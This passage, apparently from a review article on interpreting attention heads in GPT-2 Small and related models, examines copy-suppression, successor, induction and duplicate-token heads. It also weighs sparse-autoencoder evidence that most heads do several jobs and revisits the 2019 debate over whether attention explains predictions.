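Keeping only L10H7's copy suppression avoids 76.9% of the change in the model's output that removing the head's direct effect would cause. This figure is not the percentage of the time that the head performs copy suppression. It leaves out the head's effects through later components, but that omission is small because most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct.

The choice of measure matters more, as the 45% shows. L10H7 makes the model's prediction worse on almost as many completions as it improves, so gains and losses cancel in an average change in loss. The ablation's errors can cancel there too. Neither can cancel in the average *size* of the change. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge in their post that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens with a low probability, even if one of them is the right answer and the head has changed its logit. The ablation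 can miss such cases because it keeps only tokens that the model strongly predicts.

The method is also not very specific. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. Those scores, rather than zero, are the right baseline for L10H7's 76.9%. The ablation and the two tables of weights together make a stronger case for copy suppression, because the tables do set L10H7 apart. In the QK table, for example, the matching token's median rank is 561 or worse for every name mover.

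The researchers also developed the ablation and their idea of copy suppression together. They ran a version of the ablation on web text, looked for anything it missed that "clearly looks like copy suppression", adjusted it and repeated. The final rule is simple, so they are unlikely to have fitted it to individual examples, but their judgement of what counted as copy suppression shaped the test.

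The largest gap concerns the head's query. The QK half of the ablation selects which tokens to keep but uses L10H7's real attention weights for them, so it doesn't show that the model's prediction produces those weights. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that points along the token's unembedding vector. This explained 25% of the effect. The figure rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

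Something else in the residual stream therefore helps determine where L10H7 attends. McDougall and colleagues don't know what it is, though in the name task the name movers write this extra information too. They examined the 57 cases out of 6,000 where the fitted version still went clearly wrong. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than such words occur in English. They concluded that the approximation was missing instances of copy suppression rather than an unrelated job done by the head. This is plausible, but it rests on few failures.

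As a result, the account describes what L10H7 does when it is active but doesn't let us predict exactly when, or how strongly, a context will activate it. For example, the tables show that a predicted "love" matches an earlier "love", but not how much attention L10H7 will give the earlier word in a particular sentence.

### Why a model might have such a head

Suppressing a likely word seems wasteful, since the model could predict it less strongly in the first place. McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations but don't settle on one.

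One is overconfidence. Raising an already high probability lowers the loss only slightly if the prediction is right but increases it a lot if the prediction is wrong. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make the model more confident, but L10H7 makes it less confident by spreading probability over more tokens. This fits the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that negative heads hedge. However, McDougall and colleagues write that removing L10H7's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident on balance. This is hard to reconcile with hedging, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident.

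Another explanation is that early heads learn to copy words crudely, because most words are more likely to appear in a text that has already used them, and that L10H7 corrects the excess copying. The last explanation is that sharing one matrix for embedding and unembedding makes the model tend to repeat the current token, which a negative head could counteract. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which don't share the matrix, so this can't be the whole reason.

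The mechanism also appears outside GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test picked out two of the three heads that most reduce the model's preference for the right name. Campregher, in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, studied heads that favour known facts over contradictory statements in the context, and found that they do this through general copy suppression. Strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts.

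In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) similarly broaden the label of a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found that this head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to identify whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. Their best guess is that this is a single job, but they lacked a description precise enough to test against every example, which McDougall and colleagues had for L10H7.

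### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) examined heads that advance an item in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". It tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters, using the same type of OV table as for L10H7. A head passes for "Monday" if attending to it raises the logit of "Tuesday" above those of the other days, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the items. This test is easier than the one for L10H7 because the logit of "Tuesday" only has to exceed those of six other words, not those of the whole vocabulary.

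Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, though not in GPT-2 Large. They first saw these heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, but the one they studied in detail was L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B.

That head partly relies on directions that represent the last digit of an item's place in its sequence. One such direction is present in "2", "32", "second" and "February". Subtracting the direction for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 makes the head output "eighth". Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months when the new digit was larger than the old one. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head generally favours later items. The edits failed for days and letters.

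To see how the head behaves in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues mean-ablated its direct effect across 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. About a third came from completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens and predicting items in a sequence beyond the next one. The remaining 28.7% fitted none of these categories.

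On each of 64 passages with numbered lists, however, L12H0 contributed more to the right answer than any other head. So the model depends on this head to continue a list, but continuing sequences is less than half of what the head does. Gould and colleagues call it polysemantic. If they had tested it only on lists, "successor head" would have seemed like a complete description.

### A head that avoids the current token

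L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to other members of the same category. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "blue" and "green", but no word attends to itself or another copy of itself. If the context contains no other member of the category, the head attends to the first token. In an earlier inspection of all 144 heads, L1H5 was described only as related to succession or pairs.

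In a short 2025 project, researchers traced how this works. They mixed words from hand-picked categories and scored every head on how much it attended from one word to others in the same category, and L1H5 stood out. Mean-ablating the position vectors or the first attention layer hardly changed its attention pattern, so the pattern depends almost entirely on which tokens are present.

The explanation lies in the symmetric part of the QK matrix. The antisymmetric part always gives a vector a score of zero with itself, so it can't prevent a token from attending to itself. The symmetric part gives two vectors $x$ and $y$ the score

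$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, (p_k \cdot x)(p_k \cdot y)$$

where the $p_k$ are its eigenvectors and the $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalues. In an invented example, one direction represents "animal" and has eigenvalue 2, and another distinguishes individual animals and has eigenvalue −3. If "dog" is (1, 0.6) and "cat" is (1, −0.6), then "dog" scores 2 − 1.08 = 0.92 with itself and 2 + 1.08 = 3.08 with "cat". The negative eigenvalue penalises similarity in the second direction, so the best match is a word that is related but not identical.

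Of the 64 eigenvalues the researchers computed, 33 were negative. That count is weak evidence, since about half would be negative in a random matrix. The stronger evidence is that when they set the negative eigenvalues to zero or made them positive, each token's score with itself rose, while related words still matched.

All of this concerns where L1H5 attends. The project did not examine what the head writes or ablate it to see whether the model's predictions change. It also gave no figure for how much of the head's attention in ordinary text the category rule explains.

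A head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows why such a figure matters. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But when they returned to ordinary text, the rule was much harder to see. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places from the same region.

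## The case that most heads do several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them do several unrelated jobs (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). If so, a label such as "previous-token head" often describes only the job that a researcher happened to test. The estimate relies on sparse autoencoders, which break an attention layer's output into pieces smaller than a head.

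### Splitting a layer's output into features

Take one token position in one layer. Before $W_O$ expands it, each head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which has 64 numbers. Joining these outputs for all 12 heads gives a vector $z$ of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$f_m = \text{ReLU}(w_m \cdot z + c_m), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_m f_m\, d_m$$

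Each $m$ is a feature, and $f_m$ is its activity. The encoder vector $w_m$ and the offset $c_m$ determine that activity, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. An active feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat z$ along its decoder vector $d_m$, which has length 1. Training brings $\hat z$ close to $z$ while penalising the total activity, so most features are inactive at any position.

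Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText. Ten of the SAEs have 24,576 features, and the ones for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152. On average, between 3 and 21 features are active at a position, depending on the layer.

To measure what the reconstruction leaves out, the researchers replaced $z$ with $\hat z$ and compared the resulting rise in the model's loss with the rise from setting $z$ to zero. The SAEs avoided between 76% and 99% of the rise caused by zeroing. The researchers also looked for a clear explanation of each of 30 random features per layer and found one for 80% of them on average. Layer 8 had the lowest share, at 60%, though the small sample makes this uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 41% to 77%).

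Many features match behaviour that other methods had already found. One feature in layer 9 raises the logit of the next number in a sequence, and one in layer 10 suppresses a word that has already appeared. Others were unexpected, such as one that predicts "half" after "two and a".

### Crediting features to heads

An SAE covers a whole layer, so its features don't automatically belong to particular heads. But the 768 numbers in a decoder vector consist of 12 slices of 64, one for each head. Kissane and colleagues credit feature $m$ to head $k$ in proportion to the length of the head's slice:

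$$\text{credit}_{m,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{m,j} \rVert}$$

This is why the SAEs were trained on $z$ instead of the layer's final output. The final output sums the 12 heads' contributions into the same 768 numbers, so no head has its own slice.

If a feature relied equally on all 12 heads, each head's credit would be 1/12, or about 0.08. In an invented example, one head's slice has length 0.9 and the other 11 slices have length about 0.13 each. The first head has 81% of the squared length but a credit of only 0.38, because the lengths of the small slices add up. L7H9's credit of 0.49 for one feature therefore means that the feature comes mostly from that head.

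The credit doesn't depend on any particular text. For a given text, the researchers can use the encoder to calculate a second measure, which they call direct feature attribution, because $w_m \cdot z$ is a sum of 12 terms, one per head. They can also split each head's term by the positions it attends to, which shows which earlier words activated a feature. They ranked features by the slices because direct feature attribution takes more computation. The two rankings usually agreed, except for a few heads such as L8H5, and the researchers recommended direct feature attribution to anyone repeating the work.

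### The inspection of all 144 heads

For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest credit. One of the researchers examined the texts on which each feature was most active, the words it drew on and the logits it raised, then looked for something the ten features had in common. These are some of the results:

| Head | What its ten features have in common |
|---|---|
| L4H11 | All ten concern the previous token |
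| L6H9 | All ten continue a repeated sequence |
| L8H1 | All ten copy a preposition from earlier in the text |
| L0H5 | Nine respond to duplicate tokens |
| L3H0 | Eight respond to duplicate tokens |
| L11H4 | Nine copy a single letter |
| L7H9 | Eight concern reasons and justifications, such as "because" and "for which" |
| L0H1 | The top six all respond to "of" |

The annotator mostly didn't know which heads earlier studies had labelled, so the agreement on L4H11, L6H9, L0H5 and L3H0 supports the method. The agreement doesn't extend to every labelled head. For example, L7H9 is an S-inhibition head in the name task, but nothing in its top features suggests this role.

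Features in layers 0 to 3 mostly respond to single words and word pairs. They become more abstract up to layer 9, where some heads concentrate on topics such as medical diagnoses. The features become simpler again in the last layer. Across the model, 39 heads showed a grouping that the annotator had not seen in any earlier head.

The annotator sorted the heads by how well their ten features fitted together:

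| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed than that | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% estimate of polysemantic heads includes every head outside the first row, even those with one or two odd features. Classifying those heads as monosemantic would lower the estimate to 85%.

### Two tasks that depend on L10H2

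Kissane and colleagues checked one head, L10H2, without using the SAE. Some of its top features copy a digit from earlier in the text, such as the second 8 in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". Others predict the random-looking characters at the end of a web address, such as those after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 raised the loss the most on both tasks.

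L10H2 is also a backup name mover in the name task, where it attends to both names and copies them. Copying names and copying digits could count as one job, but predicting the end of a web address can't be part of that job, because the characters haven't appeared earlier in the prompt. However, L10H2 would also come top on both tasks if removing it harmed almost every prediction. A third task that didn't need L10H2 would have helped to rule this out.

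Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating a head with several jobs disrupts all of them at once, so the ablation shows that the head matters but not what it does. A narrow task avoids part of this problem. On the digit prompts, for example, ablating L10H2 measures how much it matters for copying digits.

### Two induction heads with different requirements

L5H1 and L5H5 have almost the same induction score on repeated random tokens, so it is not obvious why a model would need both in one layer. Their SAE features suggest that the two heads may respond to matches of different lengths. Each head has a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. In the strongest example for L5H1's feature, the four tokens before the hyphen match an earlier passage. In most examples for L5H5's feature, only one token matches.

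Kissane and colleagues suspected that L5H1 specialises in "long-prefix" induction, which requires at least two matching tokens. After "A B C … A B", such a head attends to C because both A and B match. The standard induction score can't distinguish long-prefix induction from ordinary induction.

They tested the idea in several ways that didn't involve the SAE:

- On random sequences with matches of different lengths, L5H1's induction score rose from less than 0.3 for a single matching token to more than 0.7 for longer matches. L5H5's score was already about 0.7 for a single token.
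- In real text with long matches, they replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B still matched. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.
- L5H1's direct effect on the logit of the right token increased sharply with longer matches, and L5H5's stayed roughly constant.
- In a random sample of ordinary text, L5H1 mostly attended strongly where there was a long match, and L5H5 where there was a single-token match.

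This is among the best-supported distinctions between two heads in GPT-2 Small, because every test supports it and the replacement experiment changes only one token. It may be related to Li's finding that removing the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix badly damages induction in L5H1 but hardly affects it in L5H5.

The result shows that the label "induction head" covers two jobs done by different heads, not that either head is polysemantic. Earlier researchers had found long-prefix induction in a two-layer model, but both of that model's induction heads did it. GPT-2 Medium shows signs of the same specialisation as GPT-2 Small.

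### What the 90% depends on

Kissane and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. One unrelated feature is enough to show that a head does more than one job, but a head with ten related features might still do another job that an eleventh would reveal. This argument holds only if the annotator correctly judges which features are unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that the annotator may have missed patterns that ten examples don't reveal, and that an SAE can learn misleading features. Either error would make the figure too high.

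Ten features is also a small sample. If each layer's features were divided evenly among its heads, every head would have at least 2,048, though some of these are almost never active. The features are also ranked by how much of each comes from one head, not by how often they are active or how much they change the output. Nearly all of a head's activity could serve one job, and the head would still count as polysemantic if two rare features ranked highly. For L10H7, however, McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's direct effect is explained by copy suppression on ordinary text.

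The hardest problem is deciding when several narrow jobs should count as one broad job. All of L5H10's top features respond to the topic of the text and raise the logits of related words. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated. But all of these features can also be described as raising words that fit the topic, and the researchers accept that L5H10 could count as a general context head with one job. They used a strict standard for calling a head monosemantic, and a more lenient annotator could have reported a much lower share of polysemantic heads from the same features.

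The name mover L9H9 also looks less specialised under other methods than it did in the inspection. There, its ten features formed a single group, which the annotator summarised as copying, usually of names, with some induction. Elhelo and Geva, who infer relations from a head's weights, found that all three name movers and both negative name movers implement many relations besides name copying. *Beyond Components* (2025) split L9H9's matrices into directions and reported a richer structure than the label suggests. One direction, for example, gives high attention scores to names and places and low scores to verbs and function words.

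These results show that "name mover" is too narrow a description of L9H9, but not that the head has unrelated jobs. A direction that favours names and places is close to what one would expect from a name mover. A head that copies whatever it attends to, along with similar words, could also score on many relations while doing only one thing.

Most of the features in the inspection were interpretable, and the difficulty was fitting a head's features under one description. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inaccurately cites the inspection as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of heads.

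The evidence is strong that a short label leaves out much of what most heads in GPT-2 Small do, but weaker that most heads are like L10H2, which does several jobs that no reasonable description could combine.

### Three separate jobs or one broad one

Luger and colleagues examined two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that help show when a head might count as doing several jobs. Earlier work had labelled one of them a line-width head, because it attends from each line break to the previous one and helps compute the line's length. In ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a year to the first when the model's tokenizer splits the year in two, as it splits 1776 into "1" and "776". It does the same with long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

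The head seems to treat the years and the long words differently, although both could be described as joining the parts of a split item. The researchers took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and collected its queries, keys and outputs. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, and accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

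Even so, the description of each job was incomplete. When the researchers varied the year in an otherwise fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had suggested a cutoff.

The other is the multiple-choice head mentioned earlier, which seems to find the content the model is about to repeat. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. Its OV circuit copies content from the attended position in every example the researchers examined. Its QK circuit is harder to summarise because it matches different features in a quiz, a sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue.

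To find out whether these are separate jobs, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head's own weights bring them together. For the line-width head, all the features nearest to a feature about years were also about years.

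This comparison is a better test than asking whether features sound related, because it depends on the head's weights, not on an annotator's vocabulary. It could help with ambiguous cases such as L5H10. So far, the evidence on the answer-selection head covers only a handful of examples, and the researchers aren't fully convinced that it has a single job. For the line-width head, they also suggest a more direct test, in which three heads that each do one of the jobs would replace it and should together reproduce its original output, but they did not run it.

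### One job across several heads

A head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job. The inspection of GPT-2 Small couldn't detect shared jobs, because the features were deliberately limited to ones that each came mostly from a single head.

In attention superposition, a layer performs more jobs than it has heads by spreading them over overlapping sets of heads. A polysemantic head, meaning one that does several jobs, is not necessarily in superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head, unlike an MLP neuron, can write in many directions. It can put each job's output in its own direction, and later components can then tell the jobs apart from that head alone. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart.

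There is some evidence that heads share jobs, all of it from models other than GPT-2 Small. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside questions beginning with "Which" and raises the logit of a question mark. Three heads each contributed more than a tenth of the feature. In another study, He and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers made of much smaller units, and found that about a quarter of the units drew on several original heads. One of these units, in Pythia-160M, predicts a repeated "you" and draws almost equally on two induction heads.

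Luger and colleagues nevertheless know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real large language model. Their stricter standard requires a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are examined together. The unit for "you" wouldn't qualify, because each of the two heads makes sense by itself.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest causal evidence that heads share a job. The study used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In this model, L1H1 attends mostly to the previous token, and several other heads in the same layer also attend to it substantially. The researchers split the layer's weight matrices into simple parts, each of which can extend across all the heads. Most of the attention to recent tokens depended on one part of the query weights and one part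 of the key weights. Ablating that part of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other parts of the query weights made no visible difference.

These heads share a rule for where to attend, but in most comparisons their OV circuits overlapped only about as much as random matrices would, which weakly suggests that they carry different information forward. The researchers don't call this superposition because they haven't shown that the layer performs more jobs than it has heads.

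Previous-token scores in GPT-2 Small follow a similar pattern, and L4H11 scores far higher than the nine other heads on the list. Those nine could also be partial members of one shared mechanism, but the heads are spread over layers 2 to 6, so a component in a single layer couldn't account for all of them.

### What smaller units gain and lose

If heads are the wrong unit, researchers need another one. The main candidates differ in what they split up:

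| Unit | How it works | Models in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Describes the layer's output as a sum of learned directions and keeps the original attention patterns | GPT-2 Small, a two-layer model, Gemma-2B |
| Low-rank sparse attention head | Replaces the layer's heads with thousands of small ones, each writing in one direction | Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Parameter subcomponent | Splits each weight matrix into simple parts, few of which matter on any one input | A four-layer model with 67 million parameters |

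Kissane and colleagues used SAE features to help resolve a question from the name task. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the induction heads' position signal encoded the relative positions of the two occurrences of the repeated name. When Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time, three stood out, all of them active on a repeated word whose first occurrence came just before or after "and".

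They then tested this without the SAE. At the second "John", they patched in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from sentences with different names, extra words at the start and extra words between the two occurrences of the repeated name. These sentences preserved only whether that name first appeared before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zero-ablating those outputs counts as 0%. When they instead replaced only "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%. With five other replacements for "and", it kept between 29% and 68%. The signal therefore depends mainly on "and" and hardly at all on distance.

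The features also suggest that the label "S-inhibition head" is incomplete for L8H6. When the repeated name first appears after "and", as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head's output reduces the name mover's attention to the name after "and". When the order is "John and Mary", it increases attention to the name after "and", which is now the right answer, so the head promotes "Mary" as well as inhibiting "John". Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts. The analysis followed only the route from layer 5 through L8H6 to L9H9, so it doesn't establish that all four S-inhibition heads work this way.

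SAEs show what a layer writes but don't explain why its heads attend where they do. Their reconstructions are also too inaccurate for some purposes. In layer 0 and layers 7 to 11, they noticeably disrupted the name task, so the researchers couldn't trace the whole circuit through features.

Features can also split up a job that made sense as a whole. In layer 6, L6H9 gets at least half the credit for 158 features, 117 of which passed a test for induction. Each predicts a particular token, though the head applies one rule to all of them. Luger and colleagues attribute this to the design of SAEs and low-rank sparse attention, in which each unit writes in a single direction. Copying and succession need many directions, so these methods divide each job among many units. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, while its 12 SAEs have 344,064 features in total, although many of those features may never be active.

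Low-rank sparse attention is meant to explain the attention patterns as well. For each layer of Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, He et al. trained about 6,000 small heads to reproduce the layer's output, with only 64 active at a time. Some are more specialized versions of familiar heads, such as an induction head for last names and another for Italian. In automated tests of how well a written description predicts a unit's activity, the small heads did about as well as SAE features. But each group of 64 shares one QK circuit, so the heads aren't fully independent. Most of them are inactive, and early attempts to find pairs that work together across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do, failed.

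Parameter subcomponents stay closer to the original model because they add up to its actual weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained them so that removing any combination of the parts a given input doesn't need, even the most damaging combination, changes the output little. The number of parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers allowed up to eight times as many, so the method doesn't seem to split jobs further just because more parts are allowed. Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, used more units whenever more were available. Other researchers had applied an earlier version of the method to one layer of GPT-2 Small, but they didn't test it against deliberately damaging removals.

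## Does an attention pattern show what a head computes?

Researchers who name heads disagree about whether an attention pattern shows what a head computes, whether direct effects and ablations show which heads matter, and whether a head keeps its role on other text. The oldest of these arguments, about attention patterns, began in 2019 with networks of a different design. It bears directly on a 2026 study that relabelled L3H0, one of the duplicate-token heads in the name task.

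### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of highlighting the words with high attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction. They mostly used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention step then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns this average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

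If the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures. Jain and Wallace ranked words by how sensitive the prediction was to each one, and compared this with their ranking by attention weight. On the classification tasks, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

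If attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should also give a different prediction. "Attention is not Explanation" tested this by changing only the attention weights in a trained network. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference. A separate search on each text often found weights that were very different from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights pointed to the word "waste" and the altered ones to "was", but the network gave the same prediction. The clearest exception was a task of finding diabetes in hospital notes. When a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis, changing the weights did change the prediction.

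Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parts. Weights that a researcher finds for a single review may be ones that no trained network would produce. Because the average review in the dataset has 179 words and the output is a single number, many sets of weights will give the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that involve training new networks. In one, they forced the network to weight all words equally. This hardly lowered its performance on two news datasets, so attention did little there and those datasets can't be used to settle the question. In another, they retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on hospital notes for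 patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for such notes less surprising.

For the third test, they trained a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. One source was a second LSTM, which they trained for the fourth test to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

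| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, so they contain real information about which words matter. The alternative weights were a poor guide on three of them. But the second LSTM still matched the original's predictions with clearly different attention on all four, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained it to do. They also found that the search over single texts had made this look much easier than it is.

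Follow-up work narrowed both claims. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that a large difference between two attention patterns alone can't show whether the second is a misleading explanation or another good one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get it to attend differently.

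Despite their opposing titles, both sides accept that more than one attention pattern can give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may still offer a *plausible* explanation, one that makes sense to a reader, and that only a *faithful* explanation has to describe what produced the prediction. Kadem and Zheng credit them with arguing that causal intervention is necessary, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper doesn't make that argument.

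A label for a head in GPT-2 Small has to be faithful, but it claims less than the explanations in the 2019 dispute did, because it describes one component and not the reason for a whole prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were weak because each hidden state mixes in information from other words, so a weight on the position of "waste" isn't simply a weight on the word "waste". The same problem applies to GPT-2 Small, where the residual stream also mixes in information from other words after the first layer.

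### The same attention with opposite outputs

The 2019 experiments found that different attention patterns can produce the same output. In GPT-2 Small, heads with similar patterns can also have opposite effects on the output. In the name task, the name movers and the negative name movers all attend from the final "to" to the names, but the name movers raise the logit of the name they attend to and the negative name movers lower it. With the negative name mover L11H10 already removed from the circuit, removing the other one, L10H7, raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues saw the same split on repeated random tokens, where most of the name movers and their backups raised the logit of the correct next token and the negative name movers lowered it.

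A head's attention pattern doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. That sign comes from the OV circuit, which plays no part in computing the head's own pattern. Weighting the pattern by the length of each value vector, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, doesn't help, because a length has no sign. McDougall and colleagues could describe L10H7 as a copy-suppression head only because they had examined what it writes to the residual stream.

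The counterexample doesn't affect labels that only describe where a head attends. L4H11 attends to the previous token whatever it writes. But most labels mean more than that. Calling a head an "induction head", for example, implies that it helps to predict the token it attends to.

### A test for repeated tokens

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) used attention patterns to propose a new class of head, the membership tester, which detects whether the current token has already appeared in the context. The main test used 100 sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". For every head, Balogh divided the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence by the average attention from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position. Four heads had ratios above 50, and no other head exceeded 2.7.

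Balogh compared these heads to a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records a set of items in an array of $m$ bits. Adding an item sets $k$ of the bits to 1, and a lookup checks whether all $k$ bits for an item are 1. The filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts a new one whose bits other items have already set. After $n$ items, the rate of such false positives is about

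$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

If a head works like this, it should give more false positives as the context fills with different tokens. An early experiment seemed to confirm this for L3H0, but the contexts with more distinct tokens were also longer. Balogh therefore fixed the length at 200 tokens, varied the number of distinct tokens in the prefix, and filled the remaining places with padding. The false-positive rates are for tokens that had not appeared before.

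| Head | Attention to the first occurrence | Ratio to baseline | False positives, 5 distinct tokens | False positives, 180 distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 146 | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 74 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 53 | 62.7% | 100% |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 51 | 100% | 100% |
| Controls (L5H5, L6H9, L7H10) | | at most 2.7 | 100% | 100% |

Balogh kept L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 as membership testers but reclassified L3H0 as a "prefix-attention head", which attends to all the earlier text whether or not anything in it matches.

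Controlling for length was a good idea, and Balogh deserves credit for withdrawing a claim that had looked strong. But the definition of a false positive is a problem. The threshold is an attention weight of 0.1, and where Balogh states the rule in full, it applies to the *total* attention on the prefix. Most heads beyond the early layers put much of their attention on the first token when nothing matches. If that token counts as part of the prefix, such a head will exceed 0.1 on almost every new token, even when it has matched nothing.

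The control heads suggest that this is what happened. L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 are three of the model's strongest induction heads. They are highly selective, and a new token gives them nothing to match, yet they score 100%. An idle head therefore scores 100% on this test, so L3H0's score fits an idle duplicate-token head just as well as one that attends to everything. Balogh reports that a related analysis gave stable results for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2, but this doesn't help much, because the first token receives far more than 0.2 on average.

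The low rates for L0H1 and L0H5 have the same weakness. Both heads are in layer 0, before the MLP that helps make heads attend strongly to the first token. When the current token has no earlier copy, L0H5 attends to the current token itself, which leaves little attention for the prefix. Its near-zero rate may reflect this default more than how precisely it matches tokens.

L1H11's rate rises with the number of distinct tokens, but total attention to the prefix could rise without any matching. Balogh doesn't give the order of the prefix, the new tokens and the padding. Suppose the padding comes before the new tokens and doesn't count as prefix. A head that spread its attention evenly over 200 positions would then put 0.025 of it on a 5-token prefix and 0.25 on a 50-token prefix, and would cross the threshold at about 20 tokens. If the padding comes last, the new tokens can't attend to it,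 so the number of positions they can attend to wasn't held constant.

### The evidence on L3H0

Balogh's other results also count against the new label for L3H0. In the sentences, when the current word was not a repeat, the head gave a random earlier position only 0.005 of its attention. A head that attended broadly to ten earlier words would give each about 0.1. The high ratio that first made L3H0 stand out is also hard to explain if the head attends to everything.

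In another experiment, Balogh replaced the second occurrence of a word with words whose embeddings were similar to the original's to varying degrees. L3H0 passed the threshold for 59% of the replacements at a similarity of 0.9 and for none at 0.4. On Wikipedia passages, L3H0 attended to earlier copies of a token 15.4 times as strongly as in the non-repeated case, compared with a ratio of 0.6 for control heads. Balogh suggests that L3H0 combines broad attention with some sensitivity to token identity, but a duplicate-token head that attends to the first token by default would explain both results more simply.

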